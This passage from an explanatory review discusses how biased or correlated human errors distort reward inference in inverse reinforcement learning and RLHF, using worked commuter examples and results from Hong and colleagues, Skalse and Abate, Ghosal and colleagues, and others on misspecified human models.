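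Some weaker assumptions about the planner also recover part of the answer. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an observer who assumes only that the agent is a no-regret learner, meaning that its average regret per decision shrinks towards zero as it gains experience. This is enough to identify the agent's preferred action in each state, but in general not to learn anything about how the agent ranks the other actions. To estimate the full reward function, the observer needs a stronger assumption such as Boltzmann rationality, under which the frequency of each mistake depends on how much reward the agent loses by making it. If Omar has been going to the café for twenty years, an observer who assumes that he is a no-regret learner will conclude that he wants cake there. If he gives in to the same temptation on every visit, the assumption is false, and further observation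 will only make the observer more confident of the wrong answer.

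## Why do correlated errors not average out?

Averaging cancels errors if they are independent of one another and have no overall tendency in either direction. One reading from a bathroom scale may be off by half a kilo, but the mean of a hundred readings is much more accurate when some are too high and others too low. If the scale always reads two kilos heavy, the mean is two kilos heavy as well. Omar's lapses at the café are like the errors of the heavy scale, because the same temptation causes all of them, so an observer can't cancel them by collecting more of his behaviour.

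### How much a shared cause costs

Suppose an observer has *n* estimates of how strongly Maria prefers the tram. Each has a random error with mean zero and variance (average squared size) s². If the errors are independent, the variance of their mean is s²/n. With s = 1, the mean of 100 estimates is typically off by 0.1, and the mean of 10,000 by 0.01.

Now suppose that every pair of errors has a correlation of r. The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus the covariances of all ordered pairs. There are n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of r·s². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

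Var(mean) = [n·s² + n(n − 1)·r·s²] / n² = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

As n grows, the second term in the bracket approaches zero, but the first stays at r. With s = 1, r = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the variance is 0.10009, about the same as the 0.1 from averaging ten independent estimates.

Correlated errors do not average out because they share a common part, such as the effect of an old timetable that Maria still believes. The rest of each error varies from one occasion to the next, so averaging cancels it but leaves the common part. Under the formula, the common part is still as likely to be positive as negative. A systematic error is worse because it always has the same sign.

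In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) work through both effects for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers. They suggest that raters under prolonged strain, for example from reading a lot of distressing material, may come to prefer answers that comfort and validate. If this affects 20% of the labels and makes a rater 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, the overall preference shifts by 3 points, however many raters there are and whether or not their errors are correlated. Correlation also makes the estimate less precise. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, their estimate is about as precise as one from 48 independent raters.

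In a Boltzmann model, a shift from 50% to 53% changes the inferred difference in reward by only 0.12, but training can magnify it. Developers usually penalise the language model for moving away from its starting point. At the ideal optimum, the odds of the favoured answer rise by a factor of exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple. All of this is a hypothesis, and the numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence that raters drift this way, and nobody has measured the correlation among raters.

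*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) describes models that learn to predict people's ratings. Systematic errors by simulated raters reduced the models' accuracy more than random errors did. R² (the share of the variation in ratings that a model explains) stayed above 0.50 when up to 30% of the raters gave randomly noisy scores. It fell below 0.40 when half of the raters consistently scored too high or too low, or used only part of the scale. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the percentages of raters differ.

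### A precise estimate with the wrong sign

By Maria's own values, the tram is worth 8 and the bus 7. Suppose she wrongly believes the tram is on time on only 70% of days, like the bus, when it is actually on time on 90%. The tram then seems to her to be worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. The true difference in the tram's favour is +1, but she misjudges it by −2 every morning and acts as if it were −1.

With β = 1, she takes the tram with probability 1 / (1 + e), or 26.9%. An observer who knows β and assumes that she is right about the timetable looks for the difference d that would produce this frequency:

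1 / (1 + e^(−d)) = 0.269, so d = ln(0.269 / 0.731) = −1

The estimate converges on −1, although the true value is +1. If the observer already knows that she values the ride itself at −1, the observer can explain the result only by concluding that she doesn't care at all about being late.

Observing more mornings makes this worse. The standard error of the estimate is 1 / √(n × 0.269 × 0.731), which is about 0.23 after 100 mornings and 0.02 after 10,000. At 10,000 mornings, the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.04 to −0.96, and the true value lies almost 90 standard errors away. The interval accounts for chance variation in Maria's choices but not for the possibility that the observer's model of her is wrong.

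Testing the model's predictions won't expose the problem either, because Maria does take the tram on 27% of future mornings. The researchers Steinhardt and Evans warn that machine learning is good at predicting what we can observe but is less useful for inferring hidden quantities, such as her values. The observer would notice the mistake only if a change affected her beliefs and her values differently.

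### More people or more situations

Watching other commuters helps if their mistakes differ. Suppose half the city underrates the tram by 2, like Maria, the other half overrates it by 2, and everyone shares her values. The first half act on a difference of −1 and the second half on +3. If the observer has enough data to estimate each commuter's difference separately, the estimates average +1, the correct value. If the observer pools all the choices, the tram's share is 61% and the fitted difference is 0.45. This has the right sign but is less than half the true size, because the Boltzmann curve flattens out at high probabilities, so overrating the tram adds fewer trips than underrating it removes.

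Pooling fails if everybody gets the same wrong idea from the same out-of-date app. Ten thousand commuters who all underrate the tram by 2 produce the same estimate as Maria alone, −1. They agree because they share a mistake, so their agreement doesn't confirm the estimate. The same problem arises with many biases that psychologists study, such as overconfidence and a weakness for immediate rewards, because studies find them in people generally.

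Observations are more useful when they are spread over situations in which the common cause differs. Suppose the errors have a variance of 1, a correlation of 0.1 within a city and none between cities, and average zero across cities. Averaging over 10,000 commuters in one city is then about as precise as averaging over ten independent ones. If the observer watches 500 commuters in each of 20 cities, the variance of the mean falls to 0.1/20 + 0.9/10,000, or about 0.005, which is as precise as averaging over almost 200 independent commuters. But if commuters everywhere underrate trams, the average over cities will be wrong too.

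A change of situation can also reveal Maria's own mistake. Suppose the city installs a screen at her stop that shows the tram's true record, and her share of tram mornings rises from 27% to 73%. If the observer assumes that the screen changed her beliefs but not her values, her later choices are the better guide to what she wants, and the estimated difference is +1. That assumption is reasonable for a punctuality figure, but less so for an advertisement, which might have made her like trams more.

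Some changes in Maria's situation don't help the observer. On Sundays she doesn't mind when she arrives, so her choice depends only on how she feels about the ride, which she values at −1. She takes the tram 27% of the time, and the observer correctly infers the −1. But her workday choices look the same, so the observer concludes that punctuality is worth nothing to her on workdays either. The Sunday data are free of her mistake, but combining them with workday data that still contain it leads the observer to a false conclusion.

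### Noise is cheap to describe and bias is not

Armstrong argues that biases are a much worse problem than noise because an observer has to explain a bias. The observer can describe noise by its typical size, without explaining why a particular bid was $22 and not $27.

He illustrates this with a simplified version of the anchoring experiment. A person values a cordless keyboard at $25, plus random noise with a standard deviation of $5. If they first state the last two digits of their social security number, their valuation becomes three-quarters of $25 plus a quarter of that number, again with noise. If the number averages 50, the average valuation is $31.25.

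The simplest account is that the keyboard is worth $25 to this person and that they choose rationally apart from noise. This could still be right after a few trials, but over 100 trials, noise of this size would almost always leave the average within about a dollar of $25. An average of $31.25 therefore practically rules it out. Armstrong finds that two better accounts remain. Either the keyboard is worth $25 and the person's judgement is prone to anchoring, or the person has no bias and a keyboard really is worth more to them after they have thought of a large number. These two accounts make the same predictions and are about equally complex.

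The data therefore rule out the simple noise model. If human error were just noise, that model would fit the data and the observer could infer the values from the behaviour. Because the error has a pattern, the observer needs a model that includes the pattern, and can put it in either the planner or the reward function.

The anchoring account uses one rule about judgement to explain what people will pay for keyboards, wine and chocolate, which is a good reason to prefer it to a long list of peculiar tastes. But a single preference could also explain these prices, namely a desire to pay close to the last number one heard. That sounds absurd only because of what we already believe about people. Another idea is to treat complexity in the planner differently from complexity in the rewards. Armstrong objects that some preferences, such as those in cooking and music, really are complicated. A rule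 that strongly favours simple rewards would count much of a person's taste in music as error.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would recognise the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. A model of noisy rationality can't represent this tendency. Shah and colleagues point out that such a model can't distinguish a student who underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier from one who overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

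An observer could put one late paper down to bad luck, but suppose the student finishes ten in a row late. If the student's estimates were merely noisy, so that finishing late and finishing early were equally likely, the probability of this would be about 1 in 1,000. An observer who doesn't allow for bias would therefore start to favour a reward function on which being late is pleasant, or at least doesn't matter.

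Assuming the wrong bias is no better. If the observer explains the missed deadlines by an excessive weight on immediate rewards, the student will seem to enjoy writing late at night. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that deletes the student's draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again. They suggest that an observer can do better by assuming that a person plans the same way in sufficiently similar tasks, so that the student's earlier papers would be informative about this one. They call this a strong assumption, because people may have different biases in different kinds of task. For example, someone who always underestimates how long writing takes may estimate cooking times quite accurately.

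### Can a lower rationality coefficient compensate?

In Maria's case, lowering the rationality coefficient β to account for mistakes changes the size of the estimated difference d but not its sign. The observer infers from her choices that β × d = −1, so d = −1/β, which is negative for every positive β. If β is 0.1, the estimate is −10, and if β is 10, it is −0.1.

Her choices can't show which β is right, since they reveal only its product with the rewards. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, points out that a claim about the correct β is therefore meaningless until the scale of the rewards is fixed. One way to fix it is to observe choices for which the rewards are known. Suppose the observer learns from another source that the true difference for Maria is +1. The β that best fits her 27% is then −1. A method that allows only β ≥ 0 will settle on 0 and treat her choices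 as random, which avoids the wrong sign but discards everything her behaviour could reveal. If the observer instead used a β of −1 for choices she makes well, such as which shoes to wear in the rain, it would infer the opposite of her preferences.

A low β is still useful when data are scarce, because it stops the observer from reading too much into a few mistakes, but it can delay a wrong conclusion without preventing it. Suppose the observer begins with odds of 9 to 1 that the difference is +1 rather than −1, and then sees Maria take the tram on three mornings out of ten. With β = 1, the probability of the true value, +1, falls from 90% to 14%. With β = 0.1, it falls only to 86%, but after 100 mornings, 27 of them by tram, it is down to 8%.

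Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested how much it helps to fit β to the person. Their simulated people moved around a 10 × 10 grid of squares in four colours, each with its own reward. The method first chose the β that best explained five pieces of feedback for each of four known reward functions. It then used that β to infer an unknown reward function from five more pieces of feedback. The researchers compared this method with a default that always used β = 1 and an "oracle" that used an exact model of the person's errors. On their scale, a regret of 0 means that the inferred reward is as good as the true one for choosing actions, and 1 means that it is no better than acting at random.

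Fitting β helped with two of the three biases tested: myopia, which is giving too little weight to later rewards, and what is called extremal bias, which is paying too much attention to the most intense moment of an experience. For people with both biases, the default method had an average regret of 0.37, the fitted one 0.11 and the oracle 0.05, with standard errors of around 0.1. Fitting β made no difference for people with an optimism bias, who plan as if good outcomes were more likely than they are. The fitted method also often did much worse than the oracle.

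These gains are compatible with the argument about signs. A short-sighted person on the grid still tends to prefer better nearby colours to worse ones, so much of their behaviour reflects the right preferences, but less reliably than the default method assumes. Ghosal and colleagues found that lowering the default β from 1 to 0.5 brought the default method's results for short-sighted people closer to those of the fitted method, while raising it to 5 made them worse. This suggests that a good part of the benefit comes from not overestimating the person's reliability.

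Their mathematical analysis supports the same conclusion. If a person never errs, the true reward function is among the best-fitting ones whatever β the observer assumes. If the person makes a mistake, the probability of that mistake under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend guessing too low when in doubt. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same asymmetry for a newer Bayesian method. With little data, the method did best when it was deliberately set to assume that the demonstrator was less rational than they really were.

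Ghosal and colleagues also found that no combination of reward function and β fitted the behaviour of strongly optimistic people well. For extremely short-sighted people, the fit was good, but it was about equally good for all the reward functions sampled, so a good fit did not show which one was true.

They then repeated the comparison with seven human volunteers, who gave demonstrations through deliberately awkward controls and also chose between pairs of ready-made routes. Fitting β significantly improved results for demonstrations (p = 0.02), and more so when the method could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for the route comparisons (p = 0.34), which the volunteers answered almost perfectly. They calculated the error bars as if the 35 trials were independent, but each volunteer supplied five of them. Trials by the same person probably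 share errors, which makes the evidence weaker.

A single β for each person can't separate the choices that a bias has affected from those it hasn't. In May 2026, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, proposed a separate β for every comparison. A second language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the rater's preferred answer reflects a cognitive bias. The method then sets

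β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

On the larger dataset, k was 30 and the threshold θ was 0.4. With these settings, a comparison with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.998 and counts almost fully, while one with D = 0.6 gets a β of 0.002 and has almost no effect.

That dataset has about 29,000 questions that tempt people into 29 kinds of bias. For each question, the researchers paired the least biased answer with the most biased one, and simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to fine-tune a language model, Mistral-7B. On 2,900 test questions, the original model had given the less biased answer 42.4% of the time. After training with β fixed at 1, it did so only 1.8% of the time, and with the variable β it did so 67.6% of the time. The researchers also varied the proportion of biased labels:

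| Biased labels for each correct label | Correct answers, β fixed at 1 | Correct answers, variable β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The result for fixed β is another case of Maria's problem. If three labels in four favour the biased answer, the fitted reward for the correct answer minus that for the biased answer is −ln(3)/β, which is negative for every positive β. Horter and colleagues also tried fixed values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and all failed about as badly. Fine-tuning pushes the language model towards whichever answer scores higher, so the model almost always gave the biased answer, and its share of correct answers fell far below the 25% found in the labels.

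Variable β avoids this problem because the judge adds information that the labels don't contain. On a smaller dataset of 205 questions, Horter and colleagues tested a version that lowered β for questions likely to provoke a bias, regardless of which answer the rater chose. It gave 9.4% correct answers, compared with 9.9% for fixed β. A version that based β only on the chosen answer reached 54.6%. There were only 21 test questions, but the gap is very large. Identifying questions likely to provoke a bias doesn't help much if the method then discounts the raters who avoided the bias along with those who showed it.

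The raters in these experiments were simulated, and the datasets specify which answer is biased, so the results don't show how well the method would work on ordinary human preferences. The method also depends heavily on the judge. For the 21 kinds of bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, the variable β raised the share of correct answers by over 80 percentage points compared with the fixed β. For the four kinds on which the judge's accuracy was close to chance, the gain was at most one percentage point. For some biases, the judge's scores tended to point the wrong way, and the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each kind to find these cases and reverse the scores.

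## How accurate must the assumed model of the agent be?

No behavioural model of a person will ever be exactly right, so it matters how much a small error in the model affects the inferred reward. The observer who didn't know about Maria's false belief had a badly wrong model. It predicted that she would take the tram on 73% of mornings, but she took it on only 27%. A better model might be off by only a percentage point or two. Progress in psychology will steadily improve the inference if an error that small leaves the inferred reward nearly right, but it may not help much if such an error can still reverse the answer.

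Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study an observer who picks the reward parameters that make the recorded actions most probable under the assumed model. They measure the error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters. They measure the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of how many times more probable the person's actions are under their real policy than under the model. The divergence is 0 for a perfect model and 0.46 for the assumed model of Maria at her true values.

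### A tiny error in the model can ruin the inference

Theorem 2, the first main result of Hong and colleagues, shows that a tiny error in the assumed model can cause a large error in the inferred reward when actions are continuous, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed model and any record of behaviour, the person's real policy could differ from the model by an arbitrarily small amount in every state and for every reward function, and make each recorded action the person's most likely one, yet the squared error in the reward would be more than half the largest possible.

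Their appendix illustrates this with a single choice. A person picks a number *a* between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of a^θ(1 − a)^(1−θ), where θ is hidden from the observer. The reward is close to *a* when θ is near 1, so high numbers are best, and close to 1 − *a* when θ is near 0, so low numbers are best. The observer assumes Boltzmann rationality, sees one choice, *a* = 1, and infers that θ is about 1. The person does follow the Boltzmann model unless their θ is below 0.001, in which case they overrate the numbers in a tiny interval around 1, which multiplies the weight on those numbers by a billion. Here the true θ is about 0, so the estimate is wrong by almost the whole range.

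The divergence is small because the interval is narrow. If the interval covers a trillionth of the range, the person picks a number inside it only about six times in 10,000, and the divergence is about 0.011. The number 1 still counts as the person's most likely choice because the probability density is highest there.

Hong and colleagues doubt that this would happen in practice, since the person's bias has to be concentrated on exactly the actions that were recorded. The example also needs an unlucky record, because over a few hundred choices about 62% would fall in the lower half of the range, and the same wrong model would lead the observer to a low θ. The theorem holds for long records only because it allows a different person for each record, with a bias chosen to fit that record.

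### When the reward error stays in proportion

Theorem 3 is the good news. It averages over the records that the person's real policy would produce, and it counts the model's errors only at the true reward and in the states the person actually visits:

E[‖θ̃ − θ\*‖²] ≤ (2/c) · (average KL divergence)

Here θ̃ is the inferred reward parameter, θ\* is the true one, and *c* is the constant in a condition called strong log-concavity. Under this condition, a plot of the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward parameters bends downwards everywhere, at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature *c*, so it has at most one peak and falls away quickly on both sides. Hong and colleagues assume that both the model and the person's real policy meet this condition.

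With unlimited data, the bound is fairly simple to derive. No model can predict the person's actions better, on average, than their own policy does. At the true reward, the observer's model does worse than that policy by exactly the KL divergence, so the best-fitting reward can improve on the true one by at most the divergence. If the true reward is at distance *x* from the best fit, the curvature means it must fit worse by at least cx²/2, so cx²/2 can't exceed the divergence.

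How useful this bound is depends on *c*. For Maria's choice under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that she takes the tram. It is 0.25 when she is indifferent and close to 0 when one option is far better, because a nearly certain choice reveals little about the size of the advantage. Suppose the observer knows only that the tram's advantage lies between −3 and 3. Then *c* is 0.045, and the bound on the squared error is about 20, compared with a largest possible squared error of 36 in that range. The actual squared error is 4, since the observer infers −1 instead of +1. The bound therefore holds, but it doesn't guarantee that the observer infers the right sign.

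Log-concavity means, roughly, that if an action loses its appeal as a reward parameter rises, it can't regain it as the parameter rises further. If raising the value of chocolate makes somebody switch from vanilla to chocolate, raising it again won't make them switch back. Hong and colleagues found a simple exception in a 3 × 3 grid. Moving up from the centre is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ, which makes it the best move when θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between. An observer who sees the agent move up could explain it by either a low θ or a high one, and a small error in the assumed model could change which explanation the observer favours.

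*Beyond Imitation* (2025) contains a similar bound, also based on curvature, for a different kind of error. If the penalty on the reward in the learning objective is strongly convex, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the gap between a learned policy and the expert's. This bound covers error from copying the expert imperfectly, so it wouldn't help an observer who misunderstands how the expert chooses.

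Hong and colleagues also work out how large the divergence can be for two particular biases. Suppose the person has false beliefs about what their actions lead to, and let Δ be the largest total difference, for any state and action, between the probabilities they believe in and those in the observer's model. Then

divergence ≤ 2 · (number of actions) · (maximum reward) · Δ / (1 − γ)²

With 5 actions, a maximum reward of 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.9, the divergence is at most 1,000 times Δ. If the person's beliefs are off by a total of 0.01 (Δ = 0.01), the bound is 10. A model that picked among the five actions at random would never have a divergence above ln 5, or about 1.6. The bound is linear in Δ, but here it is lower than that only when Δ is below about 0.0016, and Theorem 3 then multiplies it by 2/c.

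The bound for short-sighted people is similar, but (1 − γ)² becomes the product of 1 − γ for the model and 1 − γ for the person, and Δ becomes the difference between the two discount factors. If the discount factor is 0.9 for the model and 0.8 for the person, and everything else stays the same, the divergence is at most 50.

### Tests with simulated and real players

The experimental results were much better than these bounds suggest. The first experiments used three 8 × 4 grids with walls, lava, a goal worth 3 and a nearer waypoint worth 1. Each move had a 30% chance of taking the player in a direction other than the one it chose. The observer had to infer the goal's value, and assumed that the player was noisily optimal and had correct beliefs. Hong and colleagues gave the simulated player one of two biases. An overconfident player underestimated the chance of slipping and headed for the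 goal past the lava, even when the waypoint was close and safe. A short-sighted player settled for the waypoint too readily.

In all three grids, the error in the inferred value grew less than proportionally with the divergence, and small divergences came with small errors. The formula for false beliefs does little to explain these results, because with five actions and a discount factor of 0.98 it multiplies Δ by 75,000.

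The second set used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft down to a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's horizontal position. The pattern was the same for simulated players that misjudged how strongly the engines push sideways and for those that had not finished learning the game.

For the last test, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing a version with simpler controls and trained a network to imitate their pooled play. The people tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers blended this imitation with a near-optimal player to form the observer's model. As the imitation's share rose, both the divergence and the error in the pad's position fell. The result was the same when they kept the near-optimal model and blended the player's policy instead.

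This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The models improved directly towards the correct policy, whereas a psychologist who corrects one bias may still have another wrong. Each experiment also had only one unknown number. An observer who knows that a player wants to land on a pad, and only has to find out where, can't make most of the mistakes possible when the whole reward function is unknown.

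### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow every possible reward function and give the observer unlimited data. The observer finds a reward function under which the assumed model would produce exactly the observed policy. Skalse and Abate then ask whether this reward function agrees with the true one by two standards. The weaker standard requires both to have the same best policies, and the stronger requires both to rank all policies in the same order.

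By the weaker standard, the Boltzmann model works for an agent if and only if the agent takes every action at least occasionally and, in every state, takes the best action more often than any other. Maria doesn't meet this condition, because her false belief about the tram leads her to take the bus more often.

The stronger standard matters when the assistant can't provide the best option. Suppose the tram is worth 8 to Maria, the bus 7 and walking 2, and that out of habit she takes the tram on 60% of mornings, walks on 30% and takes the bus on 10%. The observer correctly infers that the tram is best but ranks walking above the bus. If the tram isn't available, an assistant using this ranking will have her walk, even though the bus is worth more to her. The Boltzmann model can meet this standard with the wrong β, but not with any other error.

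| Assumed model | Wrong rationality coefficient | Wrong discount factor | Wrong transition model | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Has no such coefficient | Not tolerated | Not tolerated | None tolerated |
| Boltzmann | Tolerated by both standards | Not tolerated | Not tolerated | Gets the best policy right if the agent takes the best action most often in every state |
| Maximum causal entropy | Tolerated by both standards (its coefficient is the weight on randomness) | Not tolerated | Not tolerated | Some tolerated by the weaker standard, but with no simple description |

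If the agent has the same β in every state, assuming the wrong β only changes the scale of the inferred rewards. If Maria chooses carefully on workdays and carelessly at weekends, an observer who assumes one β for the whole week will underestimate how strong her weekend preferences are relative to her workday ones. The observer will still identify the best policy but may rank the others in the wrong order.

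The bottom two rows look alike, but using the Boltzmann model can lead to misinterpreting a causal-entropy agent's behaviour. Such an agent allows for its own future randomness, so it may often take an action that would be second best for a flawless planner.

### Nearly right parameters

The 2023 results require exact agreement, which is a strong requirement. Skalse and Abate expected that if the discount factor and the transition model were nearly right, the learned ordering of policies "will presumably be *similar*" to the true one. A year later they showed that this similarity is not guaranteed.

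Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how close two reward functions are with a distance called STARC. It removes everything that doesn't affect how a reward function ranks policies, including shaping and overall scale, and then compares what is left. The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. They object to the plain distance that Hong and colleagues use because it can be large when two reward functions lead to the same choice and small when they lead to opposite choices. For example, if the tram's advantage is 1 in one reward function and 100 in another, the two are far apart, but the tram is the better choice under both. Advantages of 0.01 and −0.01 are very close, but the tram is the better choice only under the first.

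Theorem 4 shows that if the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, the observer can't guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5, which Skalse and Abate consider very large. Theorem 5 shows the same for the transition model. Both theorems cover the three standard models of the agent and most others that people have proposed or are likely to propose.

Maria's commute shows how such a small error can matter. Suppose that she boards the tram and gets off one time step later. The observer assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and, on top of sensible rewards, infers a bonus of 900 for boarding and a penalty of 1,000 for getting off. The discounted penalty is 0.9 × 1,000 = 900, which cancels the bonus, so these rewards fit her behaviour as well as the sensible ones alone. But if she really discounts at 0.91, the penalty counts for 910, and the tram seems worth 10 less than it should, which outweighs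 its true advantage of 1.

Errors in the transition model have the same effect. Suppose the observer thinks that the tram is punctual on 90% of days and infers an extra reward of 100 for each punctual arrival and a penalty of 900 for each late one. These cancel on average at 90%, but if the true figure is 89%, they average 89 − 99 = −10 per day. In both examples the extra rewards could be a thousand times larger, and then an error a thousand times smaller would do the same damage.

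These reward tables are implausible, so the observer could try to rule them out in advance. Skalse and Abate note that the theorems may not hold if the observer can do this. For example, if only one kind of event carries any reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best. But it is difficult to exclude the implausible tables without also excluding the true reward function. A prior that favours small rewards would rule out a bonus of 900 for boarding a tram, but it might also rule out large rewards for some of the things people care about most.

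In the same paper, Skalse and Abate also prove that a model is safe against small changes in the policy itself, whatever their cause, only if very different reward functions always lead to clearly different policies. No continuous model meets this condition, including the Boltzmann and causal-entropy models. For example, with β = 1, Maria takes the tram on 50.25% of mornings if its advantage is 0.01 and on 49.75% if its advantage is −0.01. These reward functions are opposites, yet the policies differ by only half a percentage point, about the same as the standard error from 10,000 mornings of data.

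A mistake about the sign matters little if Maria is nearly indifferent, because choosing wrongly for her lowers her reward by only 0.01 a morning. STARC ignores this because it removes the scale. But her even split may not come from indifference. If her β is 0.001, the same split means that the tram is better by 10, and then the sign matters a great deal. An observer can therefore dismiss the problem only if they know β from another source.

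According to the 2024 paper, a Boltzmann observer infers a reward function within ε of the true one if and only if the agent behaves exactly as a Boltzmann agent would with some reward function within ε of the true one. The observer interprets every error as a difference in what the agent wants, so an error is tolerable only if that difference is small. Maria's false belief makes her act like somebody who prefers the bus, and with only two options, that preference is at a STARC distance of 1 from her real one.

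*Supervised Reward Inference* summarises the earlier of these papers as showing that a wrong behavioural model almost always produces a wrong reward function. That summary is too strong unless "wrong" means anything short of perfect. A single bad case breaks a guarantee of this type, however well the method does elsewhere. Skalse and Abate suggest asking how often the error is large when the true reward comes from a known distribution, but they leave most of that work to others.

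### Mistakes about the situation

A behavioural model can describe a person's reasoning perfectly and still be wrong about what the person could do or knew. Steinhardt and Evans discuss three mistakes of this kind.

The observer may be wrong about which actions are available. Suppose the observer thinks that Maria could take a taxi, which would always be punctual and so worth 10 to her, but no taxis serve her street. With β = 1, the model predicts a taxi on 84% of mornings. She never takes one, so the observer concludes that she hates taxis, and each further morning lowers the estimate of their value to her until it reaches whatever limit the observer has set. Skalse and Abate cite work by Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan which found that errors about the available choices can sometimes be catastrophic.

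Even recognising an action can require assumptions about the agent's mind. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video of a pilot who hits back when somebody attacks him. If the blow was a reflex, it may not be evidence of his values. Software that labels it a deliberate act has assumed that it wasn't a reflex before inferring anything about his values.

The observer may also be wrong about what the person knows. If somebody walks to a closed café and the observer assumes they knew it was closed, the most likely explanation is that they wanted a walk. Similarly, if the observer assumes that people remember their passwords, somebody who keeps forgetting and resetting theirs will appear to enjoy resetting it. A person who takes a useless drug may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong packet, or may want the side effects, and each explanation implies different preferences.

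Long-term plans make values harder to infer because most records of behaviour are short. Websites record many people briefly but seldom follow one person for years, and they miss most of what people do offline. A site records a student's visits to its course notes, but probably not the exam and the job that followed. Brief records of different people are a poor substitute for a long record of one person because they can hide how individuals change. If a candidate's support rises by 2 points after a speech, 2% of voters may have switched to her, or 6% may have switched to her and 4% away.

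In one simulation, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last. The observer uses a standard model, in which she acts optimally apart from some unknown amount of noise. A perfectly rational person would do the task on the first day or never, so after six days of waiting the observer is very confident that Alice doesn't care about it. When she finally does the work, the estimate jumps back to roughly where it began, because the only explanation left is that her choices are very noisy. An observer whose model also allows Alice to overweight immediate rewards never makes this confident mistake. If the observations had ended on day six, the observer with the standard model would have had no reason to doubt that model.

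A longer record doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose somebody does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. The theory that they enjoy boring tasks predicts 99% of their days correctly. The right theory would predict all of them, but a few small errors in its account of the plan may bring it below 99%, so that the wrong theory fits better. That theory predicts that the person would ignore a short cut to the goal. In terms of Theorem 3, the two rewards fit the record almost equally well, so *c* is tiny and the bound is very loose.

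The correct theory of the agent might predict finer details, such as which chapters a student revises, better than an incorrect one. Steinhardt and Evans find this reasonable but warn that similar reasoning has failed before. Language models that used grammatical trees predicted the next word less accurately than simpler models that ignored grammar, even though sentences do have grammatical structure.

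### Why one group is hopeful and the other cautious

The clearest conflict is over the discount factor. According to Hong and colleagues, a small error in it causes at most a proportionally small error in the reward. Skalse and Abate prove that no error in it is small enough to be safe. Both results can be true because they allow different reward functions. Hong and colleagues assume that unlimited data would single out one setting of the reward parameters, and they treat ambiguity as a separate issue. In their grids, the only unknown is the value of the goal, so the reward cannot include a bonus of 900 at one step and a penalty of 1,000 at the next. Skalse and Abate allow any table of rewards, including ones with such bonuses and penalties.

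Skalse and Abate criticise the assumption of a single best reward because it is false in most real problems. They also call strong log-concavity opaque and say that Hong and colleagues leave it mostly unexamined. The second complaint is a little harsh, since Hong and colleagues published the 3 × 3 counterexample themselves and warned that anyone who relies on the bound where the condition fails could get catastrophically bad results without noticing. But nobody has shown that the condition holds for real people making decisions more complicated than landing a simulated spacecraft.

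The papers agree more about new environments. Hong and colleagues chose to measure distance between parameters partly because they could not bound performance in an unknown environment, where the dynamics may amplify a small error in the reward. Skalse and Abate found no guarantee for new environments even with a correct model of the agent, and they add that the only safe change is to the starting point. Villin and colleagues have a guarantee for new environments, but the error it allows for a wrong model of the expert is small only if the expert is nearly optimal, so it suits a skilled driver better than Alice.

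The hopeful results apply best when the designer already knows nearly everything that could matter to the person and has only a few numbers left to estimate. In that case, improving the model of human error is likely to help. If the observer must also discover what matters, the cautious results are the better guide, although they describe the worst case and don't show how common it is.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) avoids some of the difficulty by replacing the full behavioural model with a stated limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses through mistakes. The observer keeps every reward function consistent with all the limits. Suppose Maria, who takes the bus on 73% of mornings, loses at most 1 per morning on average. Then the tram's advantage must lie between −3.7 and 1.4, a range that includes the true value of 1 but doesn't settle which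 she prefers. Adding a flawless commuter with the same values who always takes the tram narrows the range to between 0 and 1.4. The observer no longer needs to know why Maria errs, but the limit has to be right. With the true advantage of 1, she loses 0.73 per morning on average, so a limit of 0.5 would cap the advantage at 0.68 and exclude the true value.

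## What can be recovered when the kind of error is known?

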